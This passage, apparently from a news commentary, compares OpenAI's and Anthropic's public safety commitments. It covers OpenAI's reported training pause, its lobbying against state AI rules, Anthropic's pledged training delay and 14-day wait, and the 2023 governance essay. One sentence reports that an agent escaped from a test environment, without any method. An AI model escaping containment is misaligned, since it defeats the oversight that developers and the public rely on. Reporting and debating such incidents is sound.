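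OpenAI has shown some willingness to restrain itself even when that puts it at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman say that it paused training in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Given Florida's request to a judge that month, the pause may not have been entirely voluntary. The New Republic reported that OpenAI has also lobbied the White House to override state rules on AI, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the public to set limits.

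Amodei made more specific commitments than Altman and Brockman did on the same day. Landymore reported that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic could abandon both commitments, and a 14-day wait is short, but outsiders can at least tell what it has promised.

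Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They took much the same position in 2023, when they and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI systems. They admitted then that they didn't know how to design a mechanism for this, and their November proposal doesn't include one.
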